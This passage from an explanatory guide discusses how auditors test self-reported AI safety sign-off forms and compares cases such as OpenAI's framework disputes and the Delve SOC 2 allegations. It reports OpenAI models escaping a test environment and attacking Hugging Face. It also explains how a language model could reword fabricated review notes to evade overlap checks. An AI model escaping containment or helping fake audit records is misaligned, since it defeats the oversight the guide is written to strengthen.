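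A capacity failure may also be the company's fault rather than the reviewer's. If every reviewer at Larkfield reports reading more than the hours allow, the company has probably asked for too much, and disciplining Adeyemi wouldn't give the next reviewer any more time.

### How much one contradiction tells an auditor

Contradictions also occur in sound forms, so an auditor needs to know how much more often they occur in unsound ones. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI sign-offs. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

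Suppose that 20% of forms contain an unsupported entry, meaning a filled-in item with no corresponding work behind it. Suppose also that contradictions appear in 40% of those forms and in 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 forms, the auditor would then find:

| | Contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with an unsupported entry | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Sound form | 40 | 760 | 800 |
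| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 forms with a contradiction, 80 (about 67%) have an unsupported entry. Of the 880 forms without a contradiction, 120 (about 14%) do. Finding a contradiction therefore raises the probability of an unsupported entry from 20% to 67%, while finding none lowers it only to 14%.

The two results are uneven because most unsupported forms in this example contain no contradictions. Someone who skips an evaluation and writes "complete" creates no conflict with any other entry. The odds that a form is unsupported start at 1 to 4. A contradiction is eight times as common in unsupported forms as in sound ones (40% against 5%), so finding one multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1. Finding none multiplies the odds by only about 0.63, because 60% of unsupported forms and 95% of sound ones have no contradictions.

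The 67% figure is sensitive to all three assumptions. If a confusing form leads 15% of honest signers to contradict themselves, the figure falls to 40%. If instead only 5% of forms have an unsupported entry, it falls to about 30%, and most of the signers the auditor suspects are honest. A company that wants contradictions to be informative should therefore make its forms clear.

Two contradictions in one form each multiply the odds by eight only if they arose independently, and often they don't. For example, if Moreau mistyped the freeze date in entry 1, that one mistake could break the rules on order in time and on identity.

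Contradictions also become less useful as evidence once signers know the rules. Larkfield could install software that refuses to accept a form until all its entries agree. Some signers would look up the right answer, which would be an improvement, but others would change whichever entry was easier. If the software did nothing else, every form would reach the auditor without contradictions and the probability would be back at 20%. The company can keep some of the information by having the software store rejected drafts.

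### Innocent causes and how to follow up

The simplest innocent explanation is a mistake. Moreau might have copied the evaluation dates from a plan, or typed a 5 instead of a 1.

Changes to the template cause contradictions that nobody would notice while filling in the form. Suppose Larkfield's old form asked for open safety issues rated "severe" and the new one asks for all of them. A signer who pastes last month's "None" into the new form has correctly answered the old question instead of the new one. Published documents change as well. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and, according to the card's change log, revised the alignment section on September 9 to say more about the limits of its tests. Two people who compared that card with another document a week apart could reach different results and both be right, so an auditor should save a dated copy before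 comparing.

Ambiguous questions are harder to spot. "Dates of the evaluations" could mean the days on which staff prepared the machines, ran the model or scored its answers. If signers interpret a question in two ways, an auditor comparing many forms should see two groups, each internally consistent. Errors caused by a template should begin on the day it changed and affect many signers at once. If nearly all of one team's errors make its releases look ready, carelessness is a less convincing explanation.

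For the clash in Larkfield's dates, the auditor can write down the possible explanations and what else would have to be true in each case:

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Staff prepared the machines from November 2 and ran the tests on November 5 and 6 | The model produced no test answers before November 5 |
| Build 7 already existed on November 2, and November 5 is the day someone recorded the freeze | The saved model has not changed since November 2 |
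| The first few evaluations used build 6 | Entry 4 is false for those evaluations |
| Moreau copied the dates from the test plan | The real dates differ, and other planned answers may have slipped in |

The auditor then asks Moreau how they filled in entries 1, 3 and 4, preferably before pointing out the conflict, because a signer who knows what is wrong can supply an explanation to fit. The auditor should separately ask the engineer who ran the tests the same question. If their answers agree, the auditor asks for one record that would look different if one of the other explanations were true, such as the time of the first test answer. Requesting every record would take Larkfield weeks and make the answer harder to find.

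If some tests used build 6, the next step depends on how the two builds differ. A change in menu wording hardly matters, but further training could alter what the model can do, so Larkfield would have to repeat those tests. Moreau should correct the form without deleting the original entry. If nobody can explain the dates, the auditor should treat the affected entries as unsupported and check Moreau's other forms, though the lack of an explanation wouldn't show that Moreau lied.

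### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Preparedness Framework

Outsiders can run the same tests on a company's published documents, for instance by comparing a model's system card with the safety framework the company promised to follow. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, regularly makes such comparisons, and in 2026 it accused OpenAI several times of breaking its own rules. Comparing documents from different companies can reveal other oddities, such as duplicate reports.

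The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI should therefore have added safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have done so. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the framework requires those safeguards only for models that can also act independently over long periods.

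Both sides rely on one table row in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One cell describes the risks from a model with High cyber capability. Its first paragraph is about people misusing the model. Its second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and warns that a model with both abilities could get past the measures OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. The next cell lists safeguards, and the item on safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" doesn't mention autonomy.

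The table's layout gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each one presumably addresses a risk in the neighbouring cell, and the only risk there involving a misaligned model mentions autonomy. Two other passages support the Midas Project's reading. In a second table, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any of the main risk categories. (OpenAI could answer that the row applies only to models that have long-range autonomy.) OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that might show that a misaligned model is safe enough. If that claim belongs in the safeguards report, it's odd to use it as a reason for not needing the report.

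The text seems to fit the Midas Project's reading somewhat better, though its drafters could honestly have meant what OpenAI now says. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was less generous to OpenAI, writing on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion. Gallagher is vice president of the Midas Project, which made the accusation, so her article gives the accuser's side.

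Unusually, the main facts are not in dispute, because OpenAI put them in the system card. It wrote that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. In a note, it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. If OpenAI had filled in an entry like Larkfield's entry 10, "Departures from the safety framework: None", it would be true on one reading of the rule and false on the other, and an auditor could not settle the question from the company's logs. The Midas Project's complaint about timing is easier to assess: OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release that depended on it.

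OpenAI's reading also requires the model to lack long-range autonomy. The company's spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy. The card's chapter on cyber tests mentions signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing body saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This evidence doesn't establish that the model had the full ability described in the framework, which includes carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction.

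A subtler inconsistency is that OpenAI used different standards of proof for different risks. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, despite having no definitive evidence for it. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. A company may have good reasons to be more cautious about one risk than another, but a reviewer should ask for them, especially when the less cautious standard removes a requirement.

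The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack makes the safeguard look more important, but it can't show what the framework's wording meant for a model released in February.

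### GPT-5.6, Astra and the missing risk tiers

The later allegations involve another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its duties under laws such as California's SB 53. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of severity for most of these risks.

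*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and hadn't done so. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same story, adds that the group found neither tiers nor sections matching the four risks in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

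OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it publishes its results in system cards and safety frameworks. It also said the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet the regulations. It had assessed all these models under the older framework.

The text of the newer framework partly supports each side. OpenAI writes that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that California requires, and that it also publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. It doesn't plainly promise to publish a tier for every risk. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and defines none for harmful manipulation, so a missing tier for that risk is hardly a contradiction. But it lists loss of control among the risks it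 currently assesses, and says it reviews the tiers before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A reader should therefore expect to find some result for loss of control.

The missing tiers also matter more for some risks than for others. The newer framework defines its top cyber tier almost exactly as the older one defines "Critical." OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical, so readers can work out that it belongs in the top cyber tier. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older levels just as closely. But readers can't convert ratings for loss of control, because the older framework tracks only parts of that risk, such as a model's ability to improve itself.

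According to Capital, Astra's card discusses whether people can control the model and describes a system that watches for misaligned behaviour in real time. The Midas Project argues that without a tier, outsiders can't tell whether these are the safeguards that OpenAI's own rules call for. This seems to be the strongest of its accusations about the later models, but it concerns only what OpenAI published. The company may have assigned a tier internally, and a reviewer with access could find out by asking for the tier and its approval date.

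### Comparisons at other companies

The plainest mismatch the Midas Project describes is at xAI. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Drew also reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, citing company documents and another watchdog, AI Lab Watch. xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. An auditor would check whether the framework contained that exception before the release, because one added afterwards can't show that the company followed its rules.

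The dispute at Google is about which model its "Deep Think" mode ran on. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of the mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after Deep Think, the Midas Project suspected from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google's records of which model it was serving would confirm or refute this. Even if the suspicion is wrong, the jump in the score is a reason to ask what the further evaluations covered.

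The auditor first has to choose the right pair of documents to compare. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two frameworks, which Gallagher describes as a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner one written for California's law. A release could depart from the first and comply fully with the second, so a statement that the company "followed its framework" is incomplete unless it names the framework and the version.

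### Errors in federal AI inventories

The closest official findings on forms like Larkfield's come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO has examined the self-reported inventories of AI uses that US government agencies have to publish.

In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), GAO reviewed inventories from 20 agencies with about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies gave comprehensive information for each use, while the other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as how far along a project was, and two listed systems that they later decided weren't AI.

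The figure of 15 out of 20 counts agencies with at least one problem, so it doesn't measure the share of entries that were wrong. Many of the problems were missing information, which a reader can see, whereas an unsupported entry looks complete. The agencies also had less to gain from a false entry than a company waiting to release a model. They have since published new inventories, which the old counts may not describe. Still, the findings show that even a simple list of AI systems is hard to get right when nobody checks it and people disagree about what counts as AI.

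GAO's February 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security describes a smaller but more revealing error in the department's AI inventory. The inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but the officials responsible told GAO that one of them wasn't AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them, but it acknowledged that the review didn't confirm whether each system was AI. The mistaken entry conflicted with nothing else in the inventory, so none of the six tests would have caught it.

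## Copied text, impossible timing and results that are too clean

Larkfield's 12 entries could all agree and still look strange when compared with the company's other forms. If Adeyemi's notes on build 7 match the notes on build 6 down to a misspelled word, an auditor has reason to ask whether Adeyemi read the new results. The auditor needs both forms to notice this. Other tests need the data behind a form, such as when people signed or the scores that led Moreau to write "No capability threshold reached".

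### Copied text and identical answers

An auditor looking for copied text collects the free-text answers from many forms and removes names, dates and the form's printed wording, because these would make every pair look alike. Software then splits each answer into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts the runs that two answers share. Suppose Adeyemi's notes on builds 6 and 7 each contain 40 different runs and share 36. Together they contain 44 different runs (40 + 40 − 36), so the overlap is 36/44, or about 82%. The auditor then reads the pairs with the highest overlap, because the percentage doesn't show which text they share.

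People who repeat a task often describe it in the same words, and some companies supply suggested text. The auditor should therefore look for a detail that ought to have changed. If the notes for both builds mention two failed runs but only build 6 had any, Adeyemi probably copied the old notes without checking them against the new results. A shared misspelling is better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two people can report the same fact independently. But it doesn't show that anyone skipped the work, since the misspelling may come from the suggested text.

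To check short answers, the auditor puts each form in a row and each entry in a column, then counts the different answers in every column. Suppose entry 9, "Open safety issues", is "None" on all 30 of Larkfield's forms. Perhaps nobody logs issues, or perhaps Brandt refuses to accept a form until the team has closed every issue, in which case honest forms will always contain "None". The auditor can tell which by looking for issues that staff opened and closed before each release. Finding none in a year of testing would suggest that nobody was keeping a log.

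### The allegations against Delve

The largest recent dispute about copied attestations concerns Delve, a company founded in 2023 that sells software to help other companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and similar audits. According to Sherry's report in the business magazine *Inc.*, an anonymous article accused Delve on March 18, 2026, of producing fraudulent audit reports for its clients. The article, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), is by someone who claims to work for a company that had used the software and to have compared notes with people at other clients. The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports.

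The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about software that scans employees' devices. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) restates this as 493 "nearly identical" reports, but one shared sentence doesn't show that the rest of the text matched. Other evidence suggests that much more of it did. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492 reports, and descriptions of clients' cloud systems were the same except for the provider's name. According to deepdelver, the word "The" was added to the start of one sentence in August 2025, and earlier reports lack it while later ones have it. Independent writers wouldn't all correct the same sentence at the same time, so the reports almost certainly came from a common template.

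Delve doesn't deny using templates. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company argues that overlapping language is to be expected because clients adopt standard sets of controls. It adds that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports.

This is a reasonable explanation for some parts of a SOC 2 report. The client describes its own systems and lists its controls, often with help from a company like Delve, and many small software companies need much the same controls. The auditor is supposed to write the tests, the results and the overall opinion. In a report on the software company Lovable, deepdelver found Delve's standard wording in the description of the systems, but the auditor's tests and conclusions appeared to be specific to Lovable. By contrast, most of the leaked reports had identical results as well.

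Another allegation is that some clients' draft reports contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the clients had supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. A further allegation is that the reports described security tools some clients didn't have. At the company where deepdelver works, staff secured their laptops by hand and uploaded screenshots of the settings, but the company's policies described a system for managing all the devices centrally. The report's tests included a daily scan of every workstation and a sample of new contractors, though the company had no contractors.

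| Allegation | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reports share text | Clients adopted the same standard controls | Whether the auditors' results match too, including any mistakes |
| Drafts contained conclusions before the evidence arrived | The conclusions were placeholders, which auditors replaced after testing | How often a result changed between the draft and the final report |
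| Reports described tools that clients didn't have | Clients approved standard text without correcting it | Whether the auditor kept any evidence of having seen the tool |

On the second row, deepdelver compared the draft and final reports of a client called Ziina and found that only a digital signature had changed. deepdelver claims the same for all the other companies in the spreadsheet but shows only a couple of examples, so a random sample of pairs would be more convincing. An unchanged draft could also mean that an auditor tested everything and found no problems.

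That explanation doesn't fit one result well. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports, which cover how controls operated over a period. All 259 list the client's cybersecurity insurance as a control the auditor couldn't test because there had been no cyber incidents. But an auditor can test this by asking for the policy. Even if the error came from a template, an auditor who read the results before signing them should have caught it within the first few reports. If the final versions contain it too, it is stronger evidence of token review than the shared sentences are.

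Delve's tone changed over the following weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that interacts with audits. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen its data and used the data for a smear campaign. In an April 3 video quoted by The Tech (2026), the founders denied that the attacker was a whistleblower.

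The accuser's anonymity matters less for claims that readers can check. They can count the matching sentences themselves, because the article links to the leaked files, but they can't check what happened on a sales call or what tools an unnamed company had. A thief might have altered the files, but Kaushik included a screenshot that he said showed the theft of Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet, which suggests that at least the spreadsheet was genuine. He accused the article of fabricating claims, but his examples were about Delve's automation, policy templates and use of open-source code, not the counts of matching text.

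Chio noted on May 21 that the allegations remained unproven, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on them since. (Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.)

### The accountants' alert of May 2026

The accounting profession has responded to the general problem without ruling on Delve. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 examinations, and its members inspect one another's firms through peer review. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), published on May 13, includes an article that treats the hours firms spend on SOC 2 work as a risk factor. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, written by the institute's technical director for peer review, explains the new guidance and doesn't mention Delve.

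The guidance treats identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures as signs that a firm hasn't designed its work around each client's risks. Such work is "nonconforming", meaning it fails to follow professional standards in all material respects. Reviewers first ask what software a firm relies on and whether its timelines are reasonable. If something looks wrong, they may select several engagements (often about five) from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with those from earlier years.

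A reviewer needs at least two reports to make a comparison, and with five can compare ten pairs. AI companies' own auditors could compare sign-offs for successive models in the same way, though they would have fewer documents, and some repetition between versions of one model is natural.

Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported in February, before the Delve article appeared, that accountants feared a push for high-volume work would reduce the work's quality and objectivity.

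### 259 reports without a security incident

All 259 Type 2 reports in the Delve leak also state that the auditor couldn't test the client's response to security incidents because there were none during the period, which deepdelver gives as three months. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that a claim of zero incidents across so many organisations should prompt scrutiny.

Suppose each company had a 10% chance of at least one incident in its three months, a figure invented for illustration, and that the companies' incidents were independent. The chance that all 259 companies had no incidents would then be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 700 billion.

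The answer depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If the word covers every employee who clicks on a link in a fraudulent email, 10% is probably too low. If it covers only a confirmed theft of customer data, the chance might be much smaller:

| Chance of an incident at each company | Chance that all 259 report none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 700 billion |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.2% | 60% |

Under the narrowest of these definitions, 259 clean reports would be the most likely outcome. The article also acknowledges that there may have been no breaches at any of the companies.

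A shared cause can explain the clean reports without any change in the definition. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the software never asked clients about incidents and filled in "none" for everybody. The chance of 259 clean reports would then be at least 5%, even if incidents were common. An auditor who sees those reports should find a shared cause far more plausible than 259 companies all avoiding incidents by luck. The wording also suggests a shared cause, since the sentence is missing a verb ("because there no security incidents") in every report.

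But the calculation doesn't show what the shared cause was. It could be innocent (a narrow definition in the template), careless (a missing question) or dishonest (a conclusion written in advance by people who knew that nobody would check it). It also matters little that the 259 files may represent fewer companies, since the spreadsheet contained test entries and repeated drafts for one client. With 200 companies and a 10% chance each, the odds would still be about 1 in 1.4 billion.

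Another statement in the same reports is harder to explain with a definition. According to all 259, none of the client's customers had ended a contract during the period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the client deleted departing customers' data. Some of the clients were young companies with few customers, but it would be odd if no client had lost one in three months. An auditor could ask ten clients for a list of closed accounts. One closed account in the right period would show the statement was false for that client.

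For AI sign-offs, the equivalent would be a company that reports no departures from the safety framework on any of its forms. The auditor should ask what the company counts as a departure before calculating anything.

### Bursts of sign-offs and false dates

Suppose Larkfield's system recorded a separate sign-off for each of the 14 evaluation reports, and Adeyemi signed all of them between 4:02 and 4:09 p.m. on November 9. An auditor can find such bursts by sorting the sign-offs by person and time and checking the gaps between them. Nobody can read 14 long reports in seven minutes, but Adeyemi may have read them during the day and signed them together at the end. Records of when Adeyemi opened each report, and any comments made earlier that day, would help show whether this happened. If Adeyemi first opened the last ten reports after 4 p.m., earlier reading can't explain those ten sign-offs.

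Automatic drafting creates bursts too. The Delve spreadsheet records two attempts to generate a report for one client 69 seconds apart, and only the second produced a valid draft. The software was only filling in a template, so although no auditor could test a company's controls in that time, the timing doesn't show whether anyone tested them before or afterwards. The hours a company spends on compliance are better evidence. The company where deepdelver works spent about four hours, plus two per employee, becoming "compliant" through Delve, and later spent more than 200 hours doing it properly. These are one dissatisfied client's estimates, but a difference that large would justify a closer look at the shorter job.

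The auditor can check the date on a form against its edit history, which records when the form was created and each time it was changed. If Moreau dated the form November 9 but the system recorded its creation on November 20, either Moreau backdated it or something else reset the creation date, such as moving the file to a new system. A change after the signature may only correct a typo, so the auditor should look at what changed and find an older copy, for example in a backup or attached to an email.

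Checking timestamps works only if the signer can't change the clock that sets them. Between 2016 and 2018, some staff at Deloitte's Canadian firm changed the date settings on their computers so that the audit software recorded false dates for their sign-offs on work papers. In September 2021, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, fined the firm $350,000 in a settled case, faulting it for quality controls that failed to prevent this.

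The typed dates would have matched the software's dates, because both came from the same altered clock. A central server that recorded when each sign-off arrived would have exposed the false dates. The same applies to AI companies, whose sign-offs are also electronic, though engineers who control a server may be able to change its clock or logs too. A false date also doesn't establish that the review was skipped, since someone may have done it properly but late, or done it on time and forgotten to sign.

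### Too little variation and the wrong digits

Repeated measurements normally differ a little. Suppose Larkfield runs a 200-question test five times, and Moreau reports 140, 140, 141, 140 and 140 correct answers. If the model had an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation between runs would be √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5 questions, so five results this close together would be very unlikely.

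However, some questions are harder for a model than others. It might always answer 130 correctly, always fail 50, and have an even chance on the other 20. The average would still be 140, but the standard deviation would fall to √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2. Engineers can also remove most of the variation by setting the model to choose its most probable answer each time. Or they may have scored the same saved answers five times by mistake. The auditor should ask for the settings and the individual answers from each run, and then have someone repeat the test.

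Final digits can show whether people measured or estimated a value. If reviewers record their reading times to the minute, roughly 40 out of 200 entries should end in 0 or 5. If 90 do, the reviewers almost certainly rounded. Rounding is innocent unless the form requires exact times, and the auditor can ask the reviewers how they measured. Digit tests need many entries and a wide range of values, so they are of little use on a form with a dozen answers.

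A lack of rounding can also be suspicious, as a well-known paper on honesty shows. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, 2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in. One of its experiments used odometer readings that customers reported to a car insurer. Customers had a reason to understate their mileage because driving more can raise the premium. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of about 10%.

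In 2021, Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who investigate suspicious research, published an analysis of the data titled *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. It found several things that real drivers would be very unlikely to produce:

- The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly. About as many cars had driven 40,000 to 50,000 miles as 10,000 to 20,000.
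- Many of the earlier odometer readings ended in round hundreds or thousands, as one would expect when people report their own mileage. The later readings showed no such rounding.
- About half of the earlier readings were in a different font. These rows appeared to be near-copies of the other half, with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added to each reading.

The last step would also explain why the copied rows lacked round numbers, because adding 613 to 40,000 gives 40,613. The case rested on several patterns together. A limit in the insurer's software might have cut off distances above 50,000, for instance, but it wouldn't have created near-copies in another font. The insurer later told NPR that it had supplied data on about 6,000 cars, but the published dataset had more than 20,000. An unusual distribution is a good reason to compare the two files. The author who had obtained the data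 from the insurer denied fabricating it.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included all five original authors, had already found no benefit from signing first in six new studies (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). A failed replication doesn't show that the original data were false, since honest experiments also produce results that don't hold up. But together with the fabricated data it leaves little support for the idea, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. Moving Moreau's declaration from entry 11 to the top of Larkfield's form would therefore probably not make the other entries more truthful, though a more demanding honesty oath might have a different effect.

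### How language models weaken these tests

A text search exposed the shared wording in the Delve reports because the template changed so little. If a language model had reworded each report, which would have taken seconds, a search for one sentence would have found few matches. Someone at Larkfield could ask a model for 14 review notes that differ in style but agree with every date and count on the form. This would defeat the overlap test and make many internal contradictions easier to avoid.

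Automated readers may not help much, since AI-written explanations also made Goldberg and colleagues' checklist assistant more lenient. Nobody appears to have measured how often people use language models to fabricate entries in AI safety sign-offs.

Invented numbers may be easier to catch. Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare (2023) had GPT-4 create data for a fictional clinical trial that favoured one eye operation over another (*Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*). Two specialists who examined the data for the journal *Nature* found that many participants' names didn't match their recorded sex, that eyesight before surgery didn't correlate with eyesight afterwards, and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Ordinary consistency and digit tests caught these problems, but GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and someone who knows the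 tests can ask a newer model for realistic correlations and digits.

Language models also cause more false alarms. Honest reviewers who use the same model to tidy their notes may produce similar phrases and equally neat paragraphs. An auditor who treats this as copying will waste time investigating people who did the work. Asking reviewers for their rough notes is a better first step than accusing them.

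Auditors can still ask for details recorded outside the form. For example, they could ask Adeyemi what the model answered to question 37 in the ninth evaluation and compare the reply with the output the test software saved.

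## Checking entries against records, staff and working systems

The saved output is useful in that exchange because Adeyemi didn't write it. It can provide corroboration, which is support for an entry from a source the entry's author didn't control. A log that Moreau can edit doesn't corroborate anything Moreau wrote. Brandt's signature doesn't either, because Brandt relied on Moreau's form.

Asking the signer is the weakest check, because a liar and an honest person with a false belief will both repeat what they wrote on the form. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, auditors of listed companies can't conclude that a control works just by asking staff about it. The standard also treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Another PCAOB standard, AS 2201, ranks asking below watching people work, reading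 documents and carrying out the control again, based on how much evidence each ordinarily produces.

These rules govern audits of company accounts and financial controls, and they don't bind anyone checking an AI sign-off. But their reasoning applies to any statement a person could repeat without knowing whether it is true.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how far to trust staff when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Some of these answers came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had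 answered with little effort, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The gap between the two figures shows how misleading the polls would have been as a measure of the company's progress, but not how much the staff exaggerated, because the figures measure different things.

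### Five ways to check an entry

Asking questions is still a sensible way to start. For entry 10, "Departures from the safety framework: None", the auditor could ask Moreau what counts as a departure and who would have reported one. If Moreau replies that nobody asked the engineers, the auditor has learned, without opening a log, that the entry is unsupported. A reassuring answer is much less useful and mainly helps the auditor decide where to look next, for example in the messages where engineers discuss changes to the test plan.

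The auditor can check entry 2, "All 14 complete", by inspecting records. The auditor opens the saved output of each evaluation and compares the number of answers with the number of questions. If an evaluation has 500 questions and the output stops after 262 answers, the evaluation didn't finish. The auditor also checks that the output identifies build 7 and that the files come from storage the evaluators can't alter. This takes a few minutes per evaluation if the company has kept the files. If it hasn't, the auditor can't confirm the entry, though missing files don't prove that the work never happened.

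For entry 8, the second review, the auditor could sit beside Adeyemi during the next release and watch whether Adeyemi opens every report and follows up on odd results. This would show more than a log of opened files, because a person can open a report without reading it. But observation covers only the release the auditor watches, so it can't show what happened on November 9. People may also take more care when someone is watching, which is a possible problem in the Basel operating rooms too.

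In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one case through the whole process, questioning each person who handles it and looking at the records they use. For entry 9, "Open safety issues: None", the auditor might choose a fault that an engineer noticed in October and trace it from the first message to the issue log, the severity rating, the repair and Moreau's form. The auditor might find that faults in an outside partner's test machines go into a separate log that Moreau never sees. One walkthrough can reveal a gap like this, but it can't show how often issues are left off the form as a result.

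The auditor can also repeat a test. For entry 7, they would send the release version a set of requests that its safeguards should block and see whether they are blocked. This is good evidence about whether the safeguards are on, but the auditor needs the old test records to check the entry's other claim, that somebody tested the safeguards before release.

A model's test scores normally vary a little between runs, so an auditor who repeats a test should allow for a small difference from the recorded score. The auditor should decide how large a gap would count as a contradiction before running the test, because it is tempting to be generous after seeing the result.

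### Tracing from the form and from the records

An auditor can find false claims by taking each entry on the form and looking for a record that supports it. If Moreau lists 14 evaluations and the auditor finds output for only 13, one entry has no support.

Checking in this direction will never reveal something that Moreau left out. Suppose Larkfield ran a fifteenth evaluation, got an alarming result and didn't mention it. All 14 listed evaluations would have complete output, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. To find the omission, the auditor has to start with the records, such as a list of every job that ran on the test machines from November 2 to 6, and check whether each one appears on the form. The same search could show that the team ran one evaluation three times and reported only the most reassuring score.

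The operating-room recordings from Copenhagen contain both kinds of error. Looking on the video for each ticked check would reveal introductions that never took place, and looking on the checklist for each check seen on video would reveal identity checks that nurses didn't tick. An auditor worried about exaggeration would spend most of the time on the first search. For an AI release, omissions may matter just as much, because the most dangerous result could be missing from the record.

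Tracing from the records works only if the list of records is complete, and someone other than the people who compiled the form should supply that list. Larkfield's computing bill could help the auditor check the list for gaps. If the test machines ran for 90 hours and the listed evaluations account for 60, the auditor should ask about the other 30. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as idle machines that nobody switched off.

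### New York's hiring-algorithm law

The thoroughness of a check can matter as much as its direction. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must obtain an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

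The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on that enforcement in December 2025. In its review of 32 companies, the department had found one instance of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance.

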